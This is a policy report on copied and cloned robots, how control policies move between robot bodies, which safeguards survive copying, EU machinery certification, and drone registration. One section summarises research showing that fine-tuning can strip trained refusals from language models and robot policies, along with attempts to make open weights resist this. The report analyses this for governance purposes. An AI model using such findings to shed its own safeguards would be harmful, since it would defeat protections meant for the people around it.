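Different people are responsible for the safety of clones and counterfeits, because clones are sold under their own name while counterfeits usually carry someone else's. The details vary by country, but legal responsibility usually falls roughly as follows.

| Type | Who is usually responsible for its safety | Does the original factory software come with it? |
|---|---|---|
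| Clone | The company that makes it, and often the importer | No, unless the company copied that too |
| Rebrand | The company whose name is on it, sometimes along with the original maker | Usually, perhaps with a different app |
| Counterfeit | The counterfeiter, or the importer or seller if nobody can find the counterfeiter | Unpredictable |
| Home build | The builder | No |

There is little evidence of cloned or rebranded robots. At a Russian arms fair in August 2022, a company showed a robot dog carrying a grenade launcher under the name M-81, and journalists identified it as a Unitree model sold online. This was a single exhibit rather than a product line. Many Chinese companies now use joints like Unitree's, but that doesn't make their robots clones, and an MIT robot dog had already made that kind of joint popular in 2018. Licensing is better documented. AgiBot sells a full transfer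 of its technology for $4 million, according to Knuhtsen and colleagues, and has outsourced its European production to a company in Serbia.

The drone market has many more examples. In August 2024 the House Select Committee on the CCP (2024), a US congressional committee that investigates the Chinese Communist Party, described Anzu's Raptor T as essentially a DJI Mavic 3 painted green. It also said that Cogito's Specta Air was effectively identical to the DJI Air 3 and that their parts were interchangeable. Anzu openly licenses its design from DJI. The committee said that the Raptor T's app and remote control ran on DJI technology, but DroneXL (2025), a drone news site, says that Anzu uses American software from a company called Aloft.

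Other cases are less open. PetaPixel's *DJI Won't Confirm or Deny Its Drones Are Being Sold* (2025) reports that the SkyRover X1 looks almost identical to the DJI Mini 4 Pro, and that a security researcher traced the SkyRover's code to DJI's cloud service. US radio filings list SZ Knowact as the maker, and according to TechSpot, DJI has neither confirmed nor denied involvement. Tom's Hardware's *Suspicious DJI clones appear on the market* describes more lookalikes that appeared within weeks of a US ban on new foreign drone models in late 2025.

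Konrad Iturbe, another security researcher, uses a program to find rebrands automatically. According to DroneXL, it searches US radio filings for the frequencies that DJI's transmission system uses. By October 2025 his list had nine names, including Lyno Dynamics, a new company whose filings contained a DJI logo. In April 2026 Iturbe linked the VooMax Breeze, sold on Amazon for $649, to photographs, batteries and paperwork in filings by a company called Fikaxo, according to DroneXL (2026).

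Matching frequencies suggest shared radio technology but don't establish who owns a company. Much of this evidence also comes from one researcher and one news site. The interchangeable parts and Anzu's licence are firmer evidence that the same design can reach buyers under several names.

If the same thing happened with robots, a rebrand would normally keep the original's brakes and force limits, and the original maker might still be able to update it. But a rule that named only the original brand would not cover the rebrand, and owners who heard about a safety recall might not realize it applied to their robot. A clone, by contrast, could have a clear maker but weaker brakes that nobody has tested.

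### Hardware as a control point

Some defenders of open robotics argue that safety rules should focus on physical parts instead of published software. Hugging Face's *Why I Believe Open Robotics Makes Us Safer, Not Less Safe* (2026) points out that people can download a model instantly but can't download motors, batteries or factories, so publishing code doesn't give anyone a fleet of robots. It also argues that secrecy makes it harder for researchers and regulators to find faults. The essay compares this to biology, where it says screening synthetic DNA orders works better than restricting publications. Hugging Face distributes open robot models, so it has an interest in this conclusion.

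Manufacturing is hard, but someone who wants one robot doesn't need a factory, because they can order an R1 for $4,900 or buy the Berkeley parts from ordinary online shops. The comparison with DNA is also weak. A DNA supplier can check whether an order matches a known pathogen, but a shop that sells drone motors can't tell from the order whether the customer is building a camera drone or a robot arm.

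Hardware is a better way to limit large fleets. A hundred basic R1s would cost $490,000 before tax and shipping, and a seller would probably notice the order. The seller would still have to find out what the robots were for, since Knuhtsen and colleagues say that companies such as Nvidia, Apple and Meta have bought hundreds of G1s for research.

For now, the weakness of cheap humanoids probably prevents more misuse than their price does. The basic models can't lift much and have no hands, which rules out most tools. They also don't officially let owners install their own programs. That requires the EDU version of the R1 or G1, which Unitree prices only on request. However, CnTechPost reports that every version of the cheaper two-armed R1 supports custom programming, so someone with a copied policy could use that robot as a body if they didn't need legs.

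These weaknesses matter less for a robot dog, which can carry 7 kilograms without hands. They also do little to prevent accidents, because a G1 weighs 35 kilograms and can hurt a child by falling over.

The hardware is also improving. Knuhtsen and colleagues report that early G1s could hold 2 to 3 kilograms with bent arms for two or three minutes, then needed about half an hour to recover. Current ones can carry 5 kilograms for 10 to 15 minutes and need only 5 to 10 minutes to cool down. People still remotely control most of those working in industry, so better control policies could make the same bodies more useful. Governments that want safety features built into humanoids will find it easier to require them while a few companies still make most of the robots.

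## Which safety measures carry over to a copied model or a different body

Gong and colleagues divide an AI-run robot into seven parts, and a vision-language-action model covers only two of them, planning and the policy. Anyone who copies the model has to supply the other five, which include the sensors, motor control and cloud services. Engineers put most of the safeguards in those five parts.

### Where each safeguard ends up

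| Safety measure | When someone copies the weights | When the policy runs on a different body |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals and cautious behaviour trained into the weights | Travel with the weights | Still present at first, but retraining can weaken them |
| Filters and monitors on the developer's servers | Stay with the developer | Lost |
| Speed and force limits in the motor controller | Stay with the body | The new body has its own limits, or none |
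| Collision checks | Stay with the robot's software, so a copier who takes only the weights loses them | Need the new body's shape and stopping distance |
| Emergency stop | Stays with the body | Works with any model, if the new body has one |

The weights of a robot policy may contain few safeguards. When Google DeepMind (2025) released its first on-robot model, it screened instructions through the Live API, an online service, and relied on separate controllers to carry out movements safely. The *Gemini Robotics On Device Model Card* advises developers to pair the model with a reasoning model that can judge whether an instruction is dangerous. *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026) repeats that advice for the current version and notes that the model outputs only movements, not text. Someone who extracted this model from a robot would not get the separate model that judges instructions.

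Filters on a server do nothing about a copy on a private computer, because the copy sends the developer nothing to check.

The motor controller keeps working whichever model sends it commands, but its settings affect how hard the robot pushes. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest robot model from Physical Intelligence, which sends its commands to a simple controller that acts roughly like a spring. The further a joint is from its target, the harder the motor pushes. Suppose a person's arm blocks a robot hand 5 centimetres short of its target. A controller with a stiffness of 1,000 newtons per metre pushes with 50 newtons, and one twice as stiff pushes with 100 newtons in response to the same command. If the robot has a separate force limit, that would cap the push.

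A collision check compares the robot's planned path with the objects around it. It needs an accurate model of the robot's shape, including any tool in its hand. If someone copies the software to a longer arm without updating that model, the check can pass a movement that drives the elbow into a wall or a person.

An emergency stop is the simplest safeguard to keep, because it cuts the power independently of the model. However, someone must be close enough to press it. On a walking robot it also creates a hazard, because a humanoid falls over without commands. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a simulated Unitree G1.

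Google DeepMind measured collision rates and movement quality on specific robots, mostly stationary two-armed ones, and treats the risks of mobile robots as outside the on-device model's scope. Yet developers increasingly market robot control policies as able to run many different bodies. According to the newsletter essay *The Qualification Doesn’t Transfer*, one set of Gemini Robotics 2 weights controls both a fixed two-armed robot and an Apollo humanoid with two different kinds of hand.

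### How engineers move a policy to a new body

π0.7 takes up to four camera views, from the front, each wrist and sometimes the rear. Moving it to a new body starts with putting cameras in similar places, because a policy trained only on views of a cup from above may misjudge the cup's position when the camera is at the side.

The engineer then matches the policy's output to the commands the robot accepts. Some policies output a target angle for each joint, while others output a hand position that other software converts into joint angles. Robots also differ in their number of joints. The *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* (2026) describes handling these differences by converting every robot's movements into one shared format, so that a given number always refers to the same kind of movement.

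Timing also has to match. π0.7 plans 50 steps at once and carries out 15 or 25 before switching to a newer plan. Most of Physical Intelligence's robots take 50 steps a second, but its UR5e industrial arms take 20. Twenty-five steps therefore last half a second on most of the robots and 1.25 seconds on the UR5e, so the UR5e may take longer to react when a person steps in front of it.

The next step is collecting practice data. Usually a person steers the new robot through the task while a computer records its cameras and joints. *Data Analogies Enable Efficient Cross-Embodiment Transfer* (2026) used 50 demonstrations per robot for each task, such as putting a pen in a cup. If each demonstration takes a minute, recording 50 takes less than an hour. Retraining the policy then took about eight hours on a single data-centre graphics card.

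Finally, the engineer runs the task repeatedly and counts the successes. Someone making a copy can do all of this without measuring how hard the robot hits things or checking whether it still refuses a dangerous order.

### How well skills transfer

Some skills transfer without any practice on the new body. Ai and colleagues trained π0.7 to fold shirts mainly on light two-armed robots, then ran it on a pair of longer, much heavier UR5e arms. They had no recordings of those arms folding laundry. π0.7 succeeded 80% of the time. Ten expert operators, who averaged 375 hours of experience steering robots but had never folded a shirt with these arms, succeeded 80.6% of the time.

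π0.7 also used a different grasp on the UR5e. Operators of the light robots had usually tilted the gripper to pin the cloth against the table, but π0.7 grasped it from straight above. Watching a policy on one body therefore doesn't reveal every movement it will make on another. The UR5e wasn't entirely new to π0.7, though, because the training data included other tasks on the same arms.

Other policies need more training data to work well on a new body. Google DeepMind tested its on-device model on two robots that it had left out of the main training, and measured how success rose with the hours of data for each task. Success rose from 6.7% to 53.3% on the SO101, a cheap hobbyist arm, and from 24.4% to 75.6% on a Dexmate robot. The previous version of the model reached only 6.7% and 33.3%, respectively, so a newer policy can make the same cheap body far more useful.

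A policy that works well on one robot arm can also perform much worse on another. *One Policy, Many Embodiments* (2026) replaced one simulated robot, ALOHA, with another, ARX, while keeping the objects and camera positions the same. The policy's success rate fell from about 89% to 35%.

A smaller change, such as a different controller on the same arm, can also make a policy fail more often. In *Embodiment-Classifier Guidance*, Han and Niranjani (2026) kept the same simulated arm but made its controller softer or delayed its commands by up to 0.3 seconds. The open-weight policy π0, with its weights unchanged, succeeded in 72% of attempts, although it almost always succeeds with the original controller. π0 has no input that identifies the body it is controlling, so it keeps producing movements that suit the original one.

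Han and Niranjani then added a small model that nudges π0's plans towards movements that had worked on the altered robot. This raised average success to 80% without human demonstrations, using about 23 trial runs per practice task in one set of tasks. But on an arm with a locked wrist, it cut success from 68.5% to 36% because the nudges required rotations that the wrist couldn't make. A correction that helps one body can therefore harm another, and the researchers couldn't reliably predict which bodies would benefit.

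These results are mostly about capability. In the benchmark that Han and Niranjani used, a run succeeds if the objects end up in the right places, so an arm could hit someone on the way and still pass. For accidents, the difficult cases are policies that work often enough for people to use them but still fail regularly. A robot with a 53% success rate fails at nearly half its tasks, and a failure is more dangerous when it is holding a pan of hot oil than when it is holding a sock.

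### Why a heavier body needs a new test

Suppose that a developer tests a policy on a light arm. In a collision, the arm behaves like a 2-kilogram weight moving at 1 metre per second, and the developer accepts an average impact force of up to 150 newtons. The arm's kinetic energy is

½mv² = ½ × 2 × 1² = 1 joule.

If a person's body stops the light arm over a distance of 1 centimetre, the average force is the energy divided by the distance, or 1 joule ÷ 0.01 metres = 100 newtons, which is within the force limit. A buyer then copies the policy to a heavier arm that behaves like a 10-kilogram weight. The masses and the force limit are invented, and real impacts are more complicated, but the comparison is still useful.

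| Arm | Moving mass | Speed | Kinetic energy | Average force over 1 cm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light arm in the original test | 2 kg | 1 m/s | 1 J | 100 N |
| Heavy arm at the same speed | 10 kg | 1 m/s | 5 J | 500 N |
| Heavy arm at twice the speed | 10 kg | 2 m/s | 20 J | 2,000 N |
| Heavy arm with a lower speed limit | 10 kg | 0.45 m/s | 1 J | 100 N |

At the same speed, the heavy arm hits five times as hard and fails the test. The old test result doesn't apply to this arm, even if the policy weights are identical and the hand follows the same path. Copying the old force limit into the new controller may not solve the problem. At 1 metre per second the impact lasts only about 20 milliseconds, so a controller that takes longer than that to detect the contact and brake will react too late.

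Speed matters more than mass because kinetic energy depends on the square of speed. The person running the policy may be able to choose the speed. π0.7 accepts a speed setting as part of its instructions, and Ai and colleagues normally set it to match the fastest 15% or so of the recorded runs. The setting describes how long the whole task takes, not how fast the hand moves at each moment, but finishing sooner generally requires faster movements.

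A speed limit in the new body's controller would bring the energy back down to its original level, and the policy can still work under one. Han and Niranjani ran π0 on a simulated UR5e whose joints could turn at no more than 0.3 radians per second, and it still succeeded in 84% of attempts when given about twice the normal time. For many household tasks, a maker could slow the robot for safety without losing much of the policy's skill, though buyers may prefer a faster robot.

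### Whether trained caution survives retraining

Retraining a policy for a new body changes the weights that hold its trained caution, even if the engineer doesn't mean to alter that caution. The best evidence comes from language models. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) retrained Meta's Llama 2 chat model on an ordinary collection of helpful instructions. Most refusals survived, but the share of dangerous requests that drew a harmful answer rose from 0.3% to about 16%.

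Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) warn of a similar problem in *Position*, a paper on the limits of governing AI through its models. Models that keep learning after release could gradually unlearn their safety training by accident. A household robot that learns from its owner would be an obvious example, although most current models don't yet learn this way.

Robot policies are retrained much more heavily than Llama 2 was. π0.7 began as a version of Gemma 3, Google's open model for text and images, and then learned to produce movements from a large collection of robot recordings. Someone who copies π0.7 would inherit any refusals in Gemma only if they survived that training. We have far less evidence about whether refusals survive retraining in robot policies than in language models, so it would be unwise to assume that a policy built on a cautious language model is itself cautious.

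Instructions can also override a robot's cautious habits without any retraining, because developers want robots to follow instructions that conflict with habit. π0.7's training data showed robots putting rubbish in the bin and dishes in a tub. When Ai and colleagues asked it to do the reverse, it did so much better than earlier versions. This helps customers with unusual requests, but it also suggests that a policy trained only on recordings of knives being moved slowly may not move them slowly when someone tells it to hurry.

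### Attempts to make open weights resist harmful retraining

Because someone with a model's weights can usually retrain away its refusals, researchers have tried to make this harder in two main ways.

One approach is to train the model against simulated attempts to retrain it. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) did this in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. Their safeguards withstood most of the attempts they tested, but the training somewhat reduced the model's general ability. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) re-examined the method in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* and found that small changes to the tests could make the protection look much weaker. They warned that such evaluations can easily overstate how durable a safeguard is.

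The other approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text related to biological threats from the data before training models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on about 300 million tokens (word fragments) of such text, far more than earlier methods had. Their other abilities weren't noticeably worse. But the models could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it in the prompt.

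This second method seems more promising for language models, but it is a poor fit for robot movements. Knowledge of how to make a pathogen more dangerous is rare and specialized, so a developer can remove it and still have a useful model. A robot, however, can do harm with the same grasping, carrying and pouring that make it useful. Filtering could keep weapons knowledge out of a model that plans tasks, but it can't prevent a policy that can carry a parcel to the door from carrying a dangerous one.

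### General-purpose language models as robot controllers

General-purpose language models can now do some of the varied robot work that until recently required a policy trained on robot data. In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), such models controlled a simulated Unitree G1 in ten household and industrial tasks. Each model practiced each task five times, then attempted it in ten new scenes. The best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 test episodes. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded in 43 and OpenAI's cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol in 41.

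Every model walked the robot to its goal in every navigation episode, and Astra succeeded every time at playing a tune on a toy piano and fitting a part onto a cart. But in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, only five dishes ended up in the rack, and no model put any laundry in the washing machine.

Tests on real machines show similar progress. The robotics company XDOF had GPT-6.2 Astra operate two-armed robots in 16 tasks, with 30 attempts at each. It succeeded 41.2% of the time, up from 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier, according to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026). The newer model could tie a knot and spread out a T-shirt, which no AI had previously done in that test. Playground, a company that ranks robot control models, places language models first and second, ahead of every specialized policy, in *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026). Language models can do some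 robot tasks with cheap hardware. In *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, Williams (2026) describes an OpenAI employee connecting GPT-6 Astra to an inexpensive arm, which painted a convincing picture of the Golden Gate Bridge after five attempts.

Protecting the weights of robot policies no longer controls access to robot skills, because a person with a robot and an account for a general-purpose model may not need a specialized policy. Moving a model to a different body can also be simpler. In *Robo-Harness K1* (2026), researchers used the same unmodified Gemini model to run three makes of simulated arm, and changed only the software that connected the model to each arm's cameras and controls.

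Part of the skill may be stored outside the weights. In Artificial Analysis' test, each model kept only the notes and code it had written during practice, and began every new scene with a copy of those files. People can share such files as easily as any other document, even if a company guards its weights perfectly. Goemans and colleagues similarly argue that software built around AI models in general spreads freely once people know how to make it.

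Running robots on general-purpose models gives developers back some control, because the strongest of these models run on company servers, where filters and account bans still work. Companies that train chatbots have also usually put far more effort into refusals than robotics start-ups have. Misuse may still be difficult to recognize, because images of a room and a series of small arm movements may not reveal what the user intends. Open models will also weaken this control as they improve. For example, *VLMs are Native Action Models* (2026) retrained a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model to operate one make of robot arm, then moved it to another make without further training.

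Safety tests for general-purpose models need to include the robots and software that people connect to them. In tests published by Anthropic in July 2026, Berman and colleagues found that the connection could matter as much as the model. When models controlled a simulated arm directly, even the best completed only 5.5% of tasks. On a set of ten tasks, giving that model a movable cursor for measuring distances raised its success from 6% to 32%. The researchers also had language models supervise MolmoAct, a robot policy, on three tasks it couldn't do alone. The strongest models completed some of them, a result that testing either model by itself would have missed.

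When a model controls a robot, its mistakes can also break things or injure people, whereas a chatbot that misreads a photograph gives a wrong answer. In one of the team's trials with a real robot dog, the language model Grok 4.1 Fast steered the robot towards its target's reflection in a glass door until someone stopped it.

For now, language models are too slow to balance a robot on their own. Berman and colleagues estimate that direct control of a legged robot takes about 83 decisions a second, while the models they tested made fewer than one every two seconds. A faster controller on the robot therefore has to handle balance and individual joint movements. *Robot-Use Agents*, an essay on MIT's website, treats these delays as temporary and suggests that AI agents may soon be able to use any robot connected to the internet. Even then, a reliable speed limit in the motor controller would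 restrain a language model just as it restrains a copied policy, provided that the robot's maker installed the limit and the owner left it in place.

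## What safety certification covers

Certification is the main legal way to ensure that robot makers fit safeguards such as speed limits. The European Union's process is a useful guide because its rules cover most kinds of machine and name who is responsible at each stage. The Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), replaces a 2006 directive on 20 January 2027.

### How a maker certifies a robot

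| Step | Who does it | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | The maker | The maker has looked for hazards, including those from foreseeable misuse, and chosen a remedy for each |
| Design to a harmonised standard | The maker | The law presumes that the design is safe in the respects the standard covers |
| Testing of a sample | The maker or a laboratory | The tested robot, with the software it had that day, stayed within its limits |
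| Declaration, sometimes with an outside certificate | The maker, and for some products an outside body | A named company takes legal responsibility |
| CE mark | The maker | The maker claims that the robot meets EU rules |
| Market checks | National authorities | Whether the robots on sale really meet the rules |

A harmonised standard is a European technical standard that the EU has listed in its Official Journal. Makers don't have to follow one, but those who don't must justify their design another way. Where no harmonised standard exists yet, the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises makers to base the risk assessment on current technical standards and take account of the latest science, partly to avoid liability.

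The Machinery Regulation always requires an outside assessment for only six categories, including vehicle lifts and safety systems that use "self-evolving" machine learning. Humanoids and robot dogs are not on the list, so their makers can normally assess their own designs. When an outside body takes part, its identification number follows the CE mark, so a genuine CE mark without a number means that only the maker has assessed the robot.

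Testing also proves much less about a learned policy than about an emergency stop. An engineer can calculate how often an emergency stop will fail from the known failure rates of its switches and relays, and designers often aim for less than one dangerous failure in a million hours. Nobody can do that calculation for a policy, so the maker has to run the robot and count its dangerous movements. If a robot works for n hours without one, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n per hour, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below one in a million hours would take three million hours without a dangerous movement, or 1,000 robots working day and night for 125 days. The count would start again whenever the developer changed the weights.

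Makers therefore put simple limits around the policy and certify those limits. Daniele Pucci, who runs the humanoid maker Generative Bionics, similarly distinguishes a machine that is clever on average from one that is safe in the worst case (*Interview with Generative Bionics CEO*, Robotics & Automation News, 2026).

### Which rules and standards exist

| Instrument | What it covers | Status in December 2026 | Learned policies and software updates |
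|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218, parts 1 and 2 | Industrial robots and the work areas around them | Published in February 2025 | Adds cybersecurity, but learned policies are not among the main changes |
| ISO 13482 | Service robots, for personal or commercial use | 2014 edition in use, with a replacement close to approval | Not mentioned in ISO's summary |
| ISO 25785-1 | Industrial robots that must balance actively | Draft | Not mentioned in ISO's summary |
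| EU Machinery Regulation | Most machines sold in the EU | Applies from 20 January 2027 | Partly covers both |
| EU AI Act | High-risk AI systems | Machinery requirements due by 2 August 2028 | Would cover some policies |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Connected products | Main duties from 11 December 2027 | Requires security updates |
| China's 2026 humanoid standard system | Priorities for future standards | Published | Not a test that a robot can pass |

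Safety standards cover factory robots best. Part 1 of ISO 10218, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), covers the robot itself, but not consumer products or places open to the public. Part 2 (ISO, 2025) covers the whole installation until the owner decommissions it. *ISO 10218-1:2025*, from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), lists the main changes to Part 1, including two classes of robot with different safety requirements and a method for measuring the maximum force of robots in the first class. According to ANSI, the United States has adopted both parts as a national standard and added a third on the use of robot cells. Another American standard, described in Automation World's *New ANSI Standard Completes Industrial Mobile Robot Safety Series* (2026), sets out what companies must do when they use mobile robots.

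Existing safety standards don't fully cover walking robots. According to the case for a new standard reproduced in MTA's *ISO/NP 25785-1*, ISO 10218 leaves out the risks of moving around, and ISO 13482 leaves out factories. Humanoids also collapse when they lose power, according to *International Robotic Safety Conference 2025*, and neither standard was written for machines that do this. If a 35-kilogram robot's centre of mass drops by 0.6 metres, the fall releases about 206 joules, ten times the energy of the heavy, fast arm in the earlier example.

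ISO 25785-1 is meant to deal with this, but only in workplaces closed to the public. ISO listed it as a committee draft in June 2026. Novanta, a parts supplier helping to write it, says in *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* that work began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, which would end in mid-2028. The draft also excludes robots whose speed and direction an operator fully controls. That could leave out many of today's humanoids, because people still steer most of those in industry remotely. Serbia's standards institute (ISS) lists a European version as a project in *prSRPS EN ISO 25785-1:2026* (2026), but the EU hasn't yet recognized it as a harmonised standard.

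The relevant standard for a humanoid in a home or hotel is ISO 13482, whose new edition was in final approval in June. Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026) summarizes a guide for industrial buyers that examined five ISO texts on humanoid and legged robots and found none published by September. It also warns that the same humanoid can fall under different standards depending on where it works. A certificate for warehouse use, even a sound one, may therefore be little evidence that the robot is safe in a nursing home.

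*Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most dealt with physical safety and fewer with cybersecurity or standards. China's standard system covers six areas of humanoid robotics and embodied AI, according to *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (Liu, 2026). Liu treats the system as a framework of priorities and notes that it doesn't require regular reports on where robots are in use.

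### What EU law requires of robot software

Several requirements in the Machinery Regulation matter for copied policies. A robot must be able to show which software it needs to operate safely, and it must record evidence when someone changes its software. It must also keep a log of new versions of its safety software for five years after each upload. According to the Regulation's introductory text, the maker's risk assessment must cover updates that the maker already foresees.

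If a machine has self-evolving behaviour and some autonomy, its control system must keep it within a "defined task and movement space". A maker can easily define the space, for example as one room of a house. Defining the task is harder when the robot's selling point is that it will try whatever the owner asks. The Regulation doesn't define "self-evolving", so it is unclear whether the term covers a policy whose weights stay fixed after sale.

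Some robots may fall outside the Regulation. It excludes machines designed specially for research and temporary use in laboratories, and household appliances that EU electrical or radio rules already cover. A university that buys an ordinary G1 probably can't use the first exclusion, because Unitree sells the same robot to everyone. The second exclusion is less clear, because a maker might argue that a robot that only does housework is a household appliance.

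The EU also changed how its AI Act applies to machines. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, from the German workplace-safety body KAN, describes the change as a late and contentious amendment. The change took effect on 27 July 2026, and EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that the main requirements for makers using high-risk AI will now be in the Machinery Regulation instead of the AI Act. The European Commission still has to write these requirements. They must apply by 2 August 2028 under the text published by the Council of the EU (2026), so the Machinery Regulation will be in force for about 18 months before they do.

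The new requirements could be useful because they must reflect the AI Act's articles on monitoring products after sale and reporting serious incidents. A maker would then have to keep checking a policy that it updates every few months. But the requirements may not apply to most humanoids. Under the AI Act, AI in a product is high-risk only if the product needs an outside assessment, and most humanoid makers can assess their own robots.

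The Cyber Resilience Act addresses hacking. As adopted in 2024, it has required makers to report actively exploited flaws since 11 September 2026, and most of its other duties start on 11 December 2027. The robot supplier ASTOR claims that robots designed to ISO 10218 meet all safety and cybersecurity requirements of this Act and the Machinery Regulation. That seems too strong, since The Robot Report says the standard covers cybersecurity only as far as it affects the safety of industrial robots. INRS, France's workplace-safety institute, reported that a separate European standard for machine cybersecurity was still in preparation in 2025. Security updates help keep strangers out of a robot but don't stop its owner from installing a different policy.

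### When new software makes the owner a manufacturer

Under the Machinery Regulation, someone who makes a "substantial modification" to a robot takes on the duties of its manufacturer. They have to assess the robot again and declare, on their sole responsibility, that it meets the rules. A change to the software can count, but only if all of these conditions hold:

- The change comes after the robot has gone on sale or into use, and the maker didn't foresee or plan it.
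- It affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk.
- The robot then needs new guards or protective devices that involve changing its safety control system, or extra measures to keep it stable or strong enough.

Suppose a restaurant has a robot arm that stacks plates, and the owner installs a downloaded policy so that it can carry pans of hot oil, which creates a new hazard. If the arm now needs a scanner that stops it when a cook comes near, and fitting the scanner means changing the safety control system, the modification is substantial. If the existing fence and speed limit already control the risk, the modification isn't substantial, even though every weight in the policy is different. The restaurant can't avoid responsibility by leaving out a scanner that the robot needs, because the modification is substantial whether or not the scanner is fitted.

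Robots sold for custom programming are a harder case. Unitree expects buyers of its EDU humanoids to install their own programs, so a new policy may not count as an unforeseen change. Responsibility could then stay with Unitree, whose risk assessment would have to allow for policies the company has never seen. Such a maker has good reason to build strict limits into the motor controller, or at least to define the permitted uses very narrowly in the manual.

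Someone who builds a robot for their own use counts as its manufacturer and must meet all the related duties, but a private owner who modifies their own robot for their own use is exempt. A hobbyist who assembles an 80-centimetre humanoid from the Berkeley plans therefore has more legal duties than one who buys a larger R1 and replaces its software. This difference is hard to justify on safety grounds, though inspectors are unlikely to visit either hobbyist.

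Importers and shops face a stricter test and count as manufacturers if they sell a robot under their own name or modify it in a way that might affect its compliance. A shop that installs a downloaded policy before selling the robot could therefore be responsible as its manufacturer even if the change isn't substantial.

### Three robots under the EU rules

The same rules lead to very different results for a certified robot, a modified one and an uncertified clone. The table assumes all three reach buyers in the EU after 20 January 2027.

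| Robot | Who is responsible in law | Who authorities could find |
|---|---|---|
| Certified robot running its maker's policy | The maker for the design, the importer and shop for their checks, and the employer for its use at work | All of them |
| The same robot after its owner installs a downloaded policy | The maker for the original design, and a business owner for a substantial modification, but not a private owner | The maker and the business, but a private owner usually only after an accident |
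| Uncertified clone bought online from abroad | The foreign maker, and any importer in the EU | Often only the marketplace and the buyer |

A certified robot has the clearest record of who is responsible for it. The maker's name and address are on the robot or its packaging, along with the importer's if the robot comes from outside the EU. The importer must check that the maker did the assessment and keep a copy of the declaration for ten years. Authorities can demand the source code if they need it to check that the robot complies. The maker remains responsible for the results of its planned updates.

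A developer who publishes a policy is probably not responsible under the Machinery Regulation after a robot's owner downloads and installs it. The Regulation covers software sold or given away separately only if its purpose is to perform a safety function, which a policy for folding shirts does not do. The robot should record that someone changed its software, but it doesn't have to send the record to anyone. An owner who replaces the motor controller could remove both the record and the original force limits.

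EU law on the clone is strict but hard to enforce. The Regulation covers distance sales, and a maker can sell a robot in the EU only if a company there is responsible for it, but a foreign seller may ignore this. A company that buys 20 clones to resell becomes an importer in the legal sense, while someone who orders one for personal use normally doesn't, because they aren't supplying it to anyone else. An employer who buys one for staff to work beside still has to protect those staff.

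The marketplace may be the easiest company to find, but marketplaces aren't on the Machinery Regulation's list of responsible businesses, so one that only hosts the seller's listing may have no duties under it. Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, requires marketplaces to collect sellers' identities. It also gives them a reason to remove illegal listings once they know about them, but some of the clones may already be in people's homes by then.

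### How far to rely on certification

Certification works best on organizations that could lose money or face legal action over an unsafe robot. An employer can be sued or prosecuted over an injured worker, an insurer can refuse to cover an uncertified robot, and a large retailer doesn't want to take back thousands of them. AgiBot and UBTech sell mostly to businesses, so certification could influence many of the humanoids now going into use. Authorities can also order the recall of a robot that meets every requirement but turns out to be dangerous.

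Peggy Johnson, who runs the American humanoid robot maker Agility Robotics, has asked US politicians to favour voluntary, industry-led standards over binding rules, according to Le Fil Robotique. Voluntary standards can work where customers insist on them, as large warehouse companies may, but they give much weaker protection to a family buying the cheapest robot online.

The main objection to certification is that it approves a design at one point in time. *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework* calls the Machinery Regulation a "limited and conservative" answer to the European Parliament's 2017 call for a law on smart robots. The objection is right for learned policies. Google DeepMind updated its main robot model four months after releasing it, and an owner can replace a policy in an afternoon. After such a change, the old policy's behavior is weak evidence of how the new one will behave.

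The objection is weaker for the parts of a robot that don't change. If a separate circuit limits an arm's force, it will still do so in five years, whichever policy is running. An assessor could test for this by sending the motor controller the most dangerous commands it will accept, instead of watching the robot do a few chores with the maker's policy. If the arm still can't hit anyone too hard, the result also applies to a downloaded policy. The limits would have to be strict, though, and they wouldn't stop the robot from delivering a dangerous parcel.

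The EU could require such a test without passing a new law. The Commission can add a type of machine to the list of those needing an outside assessment if it poses a serious risk and no harmonised standard covers it. Walking humanoids may well qualify. But outside assessors would face the same lack of standards as the makers, so the Commission would first need to decide what they should test.

Certification also does little to identify the person using a robot. Makers have to mark each robot with its model and any serial number, and for ten years businesses must be able to name the companies they bought it from and sold it to. They don't have to be able to name private customers. If police find a robot dog used in a crime, they may be able to trace it to the shop that sold it, but the shop may have no record of who bought it.

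## Drone registration and Remote ID

Certification does little to identify a machine's user, and aviation regulators have spent more than a decade trying to identify the users of drones. They first required owners to register, and then required drones to broadcast Remote ID, a radio signal that gives the drone's identity and position and the location of its operator or take-off point. The American record is especially useful because Congress asked for outside reviews of both systems.

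### How registration began

In late 2015 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American airspace, expected tens of thousands of new drones to start flying after Christmas, many of them flown by people who knew nothing about aviation rules. Its aircraft registry still ran on paper forms. The agency wrote a rule in about three months and issued it on 16 December, covering drones that weighed between 0.55 pounds (250 grams) and 55 pounds (25 kilograms). Owners had to enter their name, address and email address on a website, pay $5 and mark their registration number on the drone. A hobbyist received one number that covered all their drones, while a commercial operator had to register each drone separately.

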